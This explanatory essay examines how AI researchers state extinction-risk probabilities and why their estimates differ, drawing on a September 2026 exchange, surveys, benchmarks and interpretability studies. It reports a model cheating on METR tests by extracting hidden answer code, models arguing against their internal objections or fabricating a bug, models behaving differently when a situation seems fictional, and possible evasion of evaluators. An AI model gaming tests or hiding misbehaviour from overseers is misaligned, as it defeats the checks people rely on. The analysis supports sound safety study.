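# How AI experts should communicate extinction risk to the public when they disagree about what current models are

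## What experts have told the public, and what the numbers refer to

Some of the researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that a future system could kill everyone, and some have publicly estimated how likely that is. Their estimates run from near zero to near certainty. Much of this range comes from disagreement about what current AI models can do, what goes on inside them and how far they can be developed. Nothing comparable has happened before, so laypeople can't check any expert's estimate against past cases. The experts also disagree about how to discuss the risk with the public. Some give a percentage, others refuse to, and a few think percentages distract from the issue. Few people followed this dispute until September 2026.

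### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and the deadline he gave was the end of the decade. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work and which nobody agrees exists yet. He insisted that the post was not a marketing stunt and said that, if anything, senior people choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and admit to fear in private. He hoped laboratories would agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making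 models more capable.

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment means making an AI system reliably act on the aims its developers or users intend.) "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote. His own estimate was ">10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was making a real effort but still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and he saw no clear sign that it was on course to find one.

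Hubinger then added a qualification that several early reports left out. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints it along with most of both posts. He thought that "the risk from present models is low", which is also the position of Anthropic's latest Risk Report. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human input. He wrote that Anthropic had found this happening faster than it expected. Readers who don't see the qualification may think the 10% risk comes from the chatbots they already use, when it is a forecast about a system that nobody has built, and depends on a further forecast about how soon somebody will build it. GDN Online pointed out that Hubinger did not explain how such a system would kill everyone.

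A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, leads the company's work on scalable oversight (methods for people to supervise AI systems that outperform them). According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. The three colleagues meant to agree with one another, but they named two different events and three different deadlines in a single evening, and only one of them gave a number.

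Coxon's post had over 115 million views on 9 September (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*) and over 150 million a day later (Fortune, 2026). Hubinger's reply had 9.6 million views by 9 September, according to MyJoyOnline, about a twelfth as many as Coxon's post had that day. X counts views, not people, so the audiences were smaller than these figures. Because so few of the views were of Hubinger's reply, most people who heard of the 10% probably got it from a news report or someone else's post.

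Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from reporters, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the matter later in September in an interview with CNN. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reported that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but no longer wanted to speak in what he called "unconditional probabilities". He thought that saying 10% makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice. He preferred to say that the chance of disaster is very low if companies and governments take the right path, and could be higher than 10% if they take the wrong one. He also thought that going too slowly would raise the danger, because the wrong people would end up in charge of the technology. He called the overall chance that things go wrong "not all that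 high", which is much vaguer than the number it replaces.

### The best-known estimates

AI researchers call a figure like Hubinger's a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. It is unclear who coined the term. It seems to have started as half-serious shorthand among people who discussed AI risk on internet forums, and it reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Some people who are asked for their p(doom) dislike the term. Amodei has said that he hates it, and Coxon told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly" when serious people in the industry have said on record that they think extinction is possible.

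Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects most of the estimates that the press repeats. This section presents them alongside the two statements of September 2026.

| Speaker | Stated chance | Event | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | no figure ("could") | AI kills everyone | end of the decade | 8 September 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | 8–9 September 2026 |
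| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | extinction in some reports, AI "taking over" in another | usually none | repeated in several interviews |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | 17 September 2025 |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom", unspecified | none | on record by September 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | no figure; far below nuclear war | "doom", unspecified | none | on record by September 2026 |
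| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "doom", unspecified | none | on record by September 2026 |

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, is probably the expert journalists quote most often on this. He puts little trust in his own number. He told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess". According to Harford (2026), *The problem with P(doom)*, he called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview and added that nobody really knows how to arrive at a sensible estimate. Reports also differ on which event his estimate refers to and by when. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports it as the chance of extinction and gives no date. JLW Newsletter (2026), an unsigned publication and a weak authority, gives a period of thirty years and quotes him on AI "taking over", which is a different event.

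Amodei gave his 25% on stage in Washington, when an interviewer asked him for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". Taken literally, the two figures leave no room for a future with some large harms and some large benefits, because they add up to 100%, and it is hard to believe that Amodei thinks such a future impossible. It seems more likely that he was expressing serious worry within a generally hopeful outlook and did not intend people to rely heavily on the figures. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, spoke similarly in July 2025, when he said that AI would most likely turn out well and that he had come to terms with the other possibility because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

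LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who founded the company AMI Labs, shares Hinton's opinion of the numbers but draws the opposite lesson from it. He thinks any guess is a wild one, and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, is at the other extreme, with an estimate of 99.99%. Estimates also differ widely within a single company. Sizzltek wiki, which hosts an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia's list, gives 0–10% for Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and above 80% for Paul Crowley, a computer scientist there. Such lists are second-hand and omit the context of the figures, but a gap that wide within one firm suggests that access to the newest models doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since people can work alongside the same systems and still expect very different outcomes.

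### Different questions

Extinction means the death of all humans, so a plague that killed 99% of people would not count. Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. For example, AI systems might run the armies and the economy while people live in comfort but cannot change anything by election or revolt. Many surveys of researchers combine the two in one question, and many speakers do not keep them separate. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. Axios reported this as part of the debate on extinction, but Christiano predicted disempowerment and warned of mass death. He did not say that everyone would die.

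Extinction is only one of several ways things could go really badly, so its probability cannot be higher than that of the broader outcome. Amodei could therefore hold his 25% and believe that the chance of extinction is 2%, or 20%. Readers cannot tell from his figure whether he is more or less worried about extinction than Hubinger is. Hubinger's figure, "above 10%", is only a lower bound, so he could believe the chance is 11% or 60%.

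Deadlines matter just as much. Coxon's "end of the decade" is little more than four years after his post, while Hubinger allowed ten. If the risk over Hubinger's ten years were exactly 10% and spread evenly, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%. Hubinger presumably doesn't think the risk is even, since it depends on when superintelligence arrives. A figure with no deadline, like Musk's, could refer to this decade or to the whole future of the species, and a reasonable person's estimate will be higher for a longer period.

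A further difference lies in what each speaker takes for granted. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The chance that a given driver dies today is tiny, for example, but the chance that he dies if he hits a tree at high speed is large. Many estimates of AI risk have a hidden "if" of this kind, usually "if someone builds superintelligence". Leaving aside every other route to extinction, the relation is

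P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction, if superintelligence).

Suppose one expert, Anna, thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build superintelligence within ten years, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if they do. Another expert, Boris, puts those chances at 11% and 90%. Both arrive at a risk of about 10%, so on television they would seem to agree. But Anna expects humanity to survive superintelligence and Boris expects it to kill everyone, so they would probably give a government very different advice.

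Amodei's fork has the same structure, but the condition is what companies and governments choose rather than whether superintelligence arrives. If the right path carries a 1% risk and the wrong path 19%, and each path is equally likely, the overall risk is again 10%. Describing the risk this way is more informative than giving a bare percentage because it shows what the danger depends on. But a listener would also want to know how likely the industry is to take the right path. In his CNN answer, as NDTV reported it, Amodei gave no figure for that likelihood, which could be combined with the risk on each path to calculate the "unconditional" number.

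People can also easily misread the kind of uncertainty a percentage expresses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, not from chance in the thing itself. A doctor who gives a lump a 10% chance of being malignant before the biopsy has this kind of uncertainty, because the lump already is or isn't malignant. A gambler waiting for a die to land faces ordinary chance. Axios explains that inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear something closer to an aircraft manufacturer's warning that one in ten of its next planes will crash. The AI researcher is giving a judgement, without the crash records and engineering tests that would back the manufacturer's figure.

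Most forecasters have a track record that one could check. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match outcomes, so it should rain on about one in ten of the days for which a weather forecaster said 10%. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, made such checks possible by having forecasters name a measurable event and a deadline, and then waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. Survival to 2036 would also provide little evidence about who was right, because LeCun expected it and a person who put the risk of extinction at 10% thought survival nine times as likely as extinction.

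Even so, a defined event and a deadline are useful because they show where two parties really disagree. Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. Harford reports that these systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The death of everyone would include the death of a billion, so these forecasts contradict Hubinger's "above 10%" by 2036, whether or not the AI forecasters deserve trust. It is impossible to say whether Hubinger and Musk contradict each other. Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sensibly sorts speakers by whether they think external controls on AI can work, and warns against comparing the numbers directly.

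### Five views on what an expert should say

Hubinger's post reflects the view that experts should state their personal probability, because a word like "could" lets each listener supply their own number. Opponents hold that nobody has a method for producing a meaningful probability of extinction, so experts should keep such figures out of public speech. Another view is that experts should report separately how strong the evidence for the danger is and how much remains unknown, since a single percentage blends the two. People who are convinced that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone tend to think that experts should state the danger flatly, without a number that makes it sound like a bet. Others would start with harms that people can already see, such as lost jobs, misinformation or the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, and bring in extinction later,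 if at all.

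## What experts disagree about in current AI models

None of these views explains why the estimates of extinction risk differ so much. The survey evidence is thin, but it suggests that researchers who work with the same systems have different ideas of what an AI system is, and not only different temperaments.

### Tools or agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a 1 to 5 scale and reported how well they knew certain terms from the AI safety literature.

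The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that experts overstate the risk of catastrophe. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Other respondents saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted to wait longer before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

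| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
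| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The professions hardly differ on whether advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. They differ far more on whether people could switch such systems off, so they may disagree less about whether a future system would resist control than about whether it would succeed. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers also came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

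Field thinks much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. These are correlations, and some are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlates at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI risk have more reason to read the safety literature.

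Field's own experiment is some evidence against ignorance as the main explanation. Respondents were randomly assigned one of four texts to read. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that avoided the subject of extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. A few pages can't replace years of reading, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear summary of the argument should have had some visible effect. It seems more likely that the respondents disagreed about the systems themselves.

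### What current models can do

Experts can disagree even about capability, which tests ought to settle. Two results from 2026 show how they can look at the same test and reach different conclusions.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must explore, work out the aim and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The difference lies in what the model keeps between moves. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the surrounding software, called the harness, supplies it again. ARC Prize's Standard harness supplies only the notes the model wrote. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, which is how OpenAI designed Astra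 to work.

Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing its reasoning setting. In the Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% on the low reasoning setting to 62.7% on the highest. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights a run in the Provider Adapter that scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off, 34 points above Astra's best result in the Standard harness. TNW also found that many outlets, itself included, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models had used different harnesses.

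OpenAI had complained about the official set-up before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solves all six levels of a game, though no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has a point, because human players don't have to forget their reasoning after every move. But if every developer uses its own set-up, the test no longer compares models. ARC Prize now publishes both scores as measures of different things, and believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness.

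The 99.9% result refuted ARC Prize's guess, made before it launched the test, that an AI would need many more actions than a person even in the games it solved. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize spoke of "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That claim is limited to the benchmark, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and most of life has neither. Sceptics can no longer say that models learn new games more slowly than people do, but they can still object that this ability may not carry over to life outside games.

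METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, which was supposed to be closer to real work. Its "50% time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR got three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
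|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared, it still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the publication, but METR says it did not change any conclusions for them.

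People who think of AI as a tool will probably see a badly built test here, while those who think of it as an agent see a system that looked for the shortest way to a high score and found one its makers had not intended. The scores don't show which view is right, because the disagreement is about what happened inside the model.

### What goes on inside them

One of Field's respondents wrote that large language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". This is a reasonable starting point, because developers train a language model to predict text, and people often write about what they want and fear, so a model can produce the sentence "I want to survive" without wanting anything. For the question of risk, however, a system counts as having a goal, even if it feels nothing, if some internal state steers it towards an outcome under varying circumstances, as a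 chess program steers towards checkmate.

The easiest place to look for such a state is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. METR had access to Sol's reasoning and thinks OpenAI was right not to train against it, since a model penalized for expressing bad intentions there may learn to leave them out. Even without such training, written reasoning is incomplete, because a model can work things out without writing them down.

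Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to read some of that unwritten reasoning. They work at Anthropic and mostly studied its Claude models. At each word a model holds a long list of numbers, a vector, which it updates layer by layer until the last layer yields the next word. The researchers nudged the vector at an intermediate layer, in the mathematical sense, and calculated how the final one would shift:

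J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>]

h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the vector at layer ℓ and word position t, and h<sub>final,t′</sub> is the final vector at the same position or a later one. E is the average over positions and over a thousand sample texts, which removes whatever is peculiar to one text. Multiplying an intermediate vector by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applying the model's own conversion from vectors to words produces a ranked list of words that the internal state makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

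The lists often contained words that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" in capitals rose sharply in the internal readout, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option, and the objection did not show in the text. When the researchers started its reply with a factual error instead, it argued for the error only 3% of the time.

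The researchers also intervened on a model, which matters because such readouts could be a by-product with no influence on behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work. They then tested, without interruptions, whether it would admit that it had fabricated a software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is an outright lie. When they deleted the internal representations of words such as "ethical" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22. The same deletion made no difference to the model before this training. On another test of deception, the deletion undid only part of the improvement.

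This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that nothing lies behind the text. In some safety tests the readout contained "fake" or "fictional", and deleting those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it had not done so before. A state that tracks whether a situation is real and changes what the system does plays at least part of the role of a belief. The evidence that models have goals is weaker. The readout is an unordered list of words, and "manipulation" might appear in it because a model is planning to manipulate somebody or because it has detected an attempt. Gurnee and colleagues also do not claim that monitoring these states would catch every dangerous plan, since well-practised behaviour can bypass them and some concepts have no single word.

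Consciousness is a separate question, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness behind the work, contributed to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and address the question in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). A speaker on extinction can leave it open but should probably tell listeners so. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The researchers' median probability that any AI system already had subjective experience was 1%. Most of the public thought an AI would need such experience to work as a judge or a therapist, but there was no listed task that most researchers thought required it. Someone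 who hears that an AI might "want" to stay switched on may therefore reject the warning because they believe machines have no feelings, even though the researcher was not talking about feelings.

### How far the present methods can go

Even if experts agreed completely about today's models, they could still disagree about what future models will be like. Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks text contains too little of what a child learns by watching and touching things, so a model that learns mainly from text never forms a reliable picture of the physical world and cannot plan in it. He has also argued that errors compound. If each step of an answer has an independent probability *e* of going irreparably wrong, an answer of *n* steps is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 steps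 would be right about 37% of the time, and one of 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

This formula does not apply to a model that notices and corrects its mistakes, and Astra seems to do some of that. ARC Prize observed it writing down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own compact notation. In another set-up, where it could run code, Astra wrote small programs to plan its moves and checked its predictions against what happened. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot model their surroundings at all. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's main point, because a grid of coloured squares is very different from the physical world. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, so LeCun's doubts were common, at least before the models of 2026.

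The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason for doubt. They regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories first had to reorganise around it. On this view, a model that does well on tests does not yet have power in the world, and people decide at each stage how much power to give it. Business surveys so far are consistent with this view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

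But slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily slow the AI companies themselves. Recursive self-improvement, the route to superintelligence that worries Hubinger, can run inside a few laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control, because a system that builds its own successor also shapes how that successor behaves. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to work out when the process would sustain itself. Their condition is

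ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub> + ε<sub>Ȧ,C</sub> × ε<sub>C,A</sub> > 1

*A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which they improve, and *C* is the capability of the models. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. For example, ε<sub>C,A</sub> is the percentage gain in capability from algorithms that are 1% more efficient. The term ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub> describes how past progress affects further progress, and in most industries it is well below 1 because researchers find the easy ideas first. The product describes the loop in which better algorithms make more capable models, which then find better algorithms faster. If the sum is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or computing power. If it is below 1, progress gradually fades unless somebody keeps adding people or computing power.

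By one calculation, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for AI progress to sustain itself. The actual gain is roughly estimated at 9% since coding agents came into use, which is still too low, though it has been rising. Fully automating AI research would therefore not guarantee the intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good assumed in 1965 would follow, because good ideas might become scarce too quickly or experiments might need more chips than anyone has.

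The 9% estimate rests largely on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which range from a gain of 1.4 times to about four times. In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers who produced the estimate call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is therefore weak evidence against an acceleration now and almost no evidence against one in 2029. It is also consistent with Hubinger's remark that self-improvement is arriving faster than Anthropic expected, because a feedback loop can be growing quickly and still be too weak to sustain itself.

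### How the premises change the number

In the earlier example, Anna and Boris reached the same total for different reasons. Experts can also agree about the most frightening step and still reach very different totals. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Probability of | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| superintelligence | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| misaligned goals, if superintelligence comes | 0.5 | 0.05 |
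| extinction, if a misaligned superintelligence exists | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| extinction by this route | 10% | 0.06% |

Each total is the product of the three probabilities above it. Clara's total is 160 times David's, although they agree about what a misaligned superintelligence would do. Her probability that someone will build superintelligence is 16 times his, which reflects the dispute about limits. Her probability that it would have the wrong goals is 10 times his, which largely reflects the dispute about internals. If David changed only his first probability to match Clara's, his total would rise to 1%.

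Field's clusters help to explain why experts' overall estimates vary so widely. A person who regards AI as a tool is likely to give a low probability for every step, and multiplying several low probabilities gives a very small one. If opinions on the steps were unrelated, many experts would give a high probability for one step and a low one for another, and their overall estimates would fall somewhere in the middle.

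Experts who state a total risk should therefore also state their premise about AI models. Clara could say that she puts the risk at 10% because she expects superintelligence and thinks it is as likely as not to have the wrong goals. A listener who has read LeCun would then know which part to question, and could see that evidence such as the 9% bears on the first row and hardly on the others. Stating the premise doesn't make the numbers more accurate. Nobody has data for the 0.25, and the product leaves out other routes to extinction, such as a person using AI to make a weapon.

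### A low risk now and more than 10% within a decade

The same method resolves an apparent contradiction at Anthropic. In its September 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as low, although Hubinger's estimate is above 10%. The system card covers one existing model with its current abilities and safeguards, whereas Hubinger was forecasting the next ten years.

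A doctor relying on mortality records may likewise tell a 40-year-old smoker that lung cancer is very unlikely to kill him this year, but has perhaps a one in ten chance of killing him eventually if he never quits.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR focused more on what the model could do than on its alignment, because it thinks limited capability is the more important factor preventing current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve. A low risk rating today may therefore mean that a model is too weak to do great harm, whatever its goals are, which stops being reassuring as models get stronger. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models below OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, but this rating covers only those models.

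METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean safety report on a future model could therefore mean that the model behaves well or that it hides its bad behaviour, and readers couldn't tell which from the report alone. Laypeople are unlikely to guess this, so an expert who cites a low rating should name the model it covers and say whether the rating is low because the model is weak or because it behaves well.

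### Whether wording can avoid taking a side

Words such as "wants", "thinks" and "decides" suggest an agent, while "software" and "tool" suggest something that stays under control. Critics of human-like language worry that it leads the public to overestimate AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does.

One study recruited American adults online, and 815 passed a reading comprehension check. Each participant answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles and then answered more questions. Four of the packets gave neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems. Each topic had a human-like version and a mechanical version with the same content. The human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the mechanical version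 referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet, which 97 people read, collected warnings of catastrophe.

The researchers compared changes in opinion on thirteen measures using Bayes factors, which express how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they combined the data for both technologies, twelve measures favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the thirteenth, on the competence of AI teachers, was inconclusive. The warnings had a much larger effect. Participants who read them became more pessimistic about AI's impact on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, and lost some confidence in safety testing.

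The measure most relevant to extinction is whether people fear losing control of AI. On this measure, the combined result favoured no effect of wording, but the results for language models alone and, more surprisingly, for the catastrophe packet were inconclusive. The study also covered a single sitting of well under an hour, so it cannot rule out an effect from years of headlines about what AI "wants", as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. Still, an expert preparing for an interview would do better to spend the time deciding what to claim than removing verbs like "wants".

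Experts can describe what a model has already done in neutral terms. METR's word "cheating" suggests intent, but people on both sides can accept that Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. They can also accept that "BUT" rose in Claude's internal readout, whether or not they would call it an objection. Forecasts are harder to phrase neutrally. Nobody can explain how a superintelligence might kill everyone against its makers' wishes without describing it as pursuing something, and calling this "optimisation" only hides the assumption from people who don't know the term. It would be more honest to say "goals" and admit the assumption: "I expect such a system to have goals of its own, and many of my colleagues doubt that."

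## The case for stating a personal probability

Coxon and Hubinger both wrote that AI could kill everyone, but only Hubinger said how likely he thought it was. People who think experts should give a number object that "could" covers both a 0.1% chance and a 50% chance. A minister might set up a committee if the chance were 0.1% and use emergency powers if it were 50%, so she needs to know which one the expert means.

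### What vague words leave open

Choosing words more carefully doesn't solve the problem. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an Astral Codex Ten post answering people who reject such numbers, gives the example of a team that has studied whether humans can land on Mars by 2050 and thinks it very unlikely. Reaching Pluto by then is also very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. The team needs a stronger phrase for each less likely event, and ends up with a scale that nobody else knows. Whole percentages already provide about a hundred steps in a familiar order.

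The standard cautionary tale is the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* retells from a book Tetlock co-wrote. An adviser wrote that the plan had a "fair chance" of success and later said he had meant 25%, but President Kennedy had understood something more hopeful. Nobody knows whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had read "25%", but he would at least have known what his adviser thought.

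Sceptics can be just as vague. The AI newsletter Interconnects credits Hubinger with naming a clear event, "kill all humans", but calls the probability of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing". That could mean one in a million, which would be a disagreement with Hubinger about AI, or one in 200, which may be mostly a disagreement about how small a risk deserves attention.

A number also makes it easier to correct the person who gives it. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, revised the 3.38% that he had published a year earlier. Robins is a blogger, and he shows all his steps. He first estimated how likely it was that each of several reasons for optimism was true, such as the idea that intelligence makes a system morally good. This gave a p(doom) of 42.22%, compared with 37.5% the year before. He then averaged his result with the 0.88% that he took from a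 survey of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and gave them 60% of the weight:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Readers can see that Robins's view of AI changed only a little, and that his published figure rose fivefold mainly because he now thinks his method for lowering it was wrong. He admits that the 60% is "largely arbitrary" and that he could have averaged the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives about 5% with the same weights. The superforecasters were also estimating a different event, the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Readers could not have found these weaknesses if he had written only that he was more worried than last year.

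### Hiding an alarming belief

Suppose an expert believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone and tells a television audience that "there are risks we take seriously". This is true, but people say the same about delayed trains and data leaks, so most viewers will conclude that the danger is ordinary, and the expert knows this. Choosing true words because they will leave a false impression is deceptive. It is worse when the listeners would die too and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

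Some people suspect researchers of the opposite deception, exaggerating the danger to promote their companies. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, answers that people in this circle have been publishing the same warning since the 2000s, when there was hardly anything to sell. He finds the idea of extinction too silly to believe, so he isn't defending his own side. The long record is good evidence that those who have held the belief since then are sincere, but it is no evidence that their probability estimates are right.

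Defenders of candour sometimes overlook that an expert who has no probability in mind hides nothing by declining to invent one. LeCun, for example, can honestly say that every estimate is a wild guess. The duty to state a probability applies to experts who share a number with colleagues in private but describe the risk to the public only in words.

Some experts who fear extinction from AI would still share their probability only with colleagues. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a forum post written for people who want to reduce the risk, recommends precise probabilities for listeners who understand them and ordinary phrases such as "It's risky" for everyone else. It argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that attaching a strange number to a strange claim makes both easier to dismiss. It also points out that campaigners against nuclear war and climate change mostly kept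 their probabilities for academic settings. This may be good tactics, but it gives the less informative account to the people who know least, and they would have reason to feel cheated if they later learned that by "risky" the speaker had meant 30%.

### What a number does for a decision

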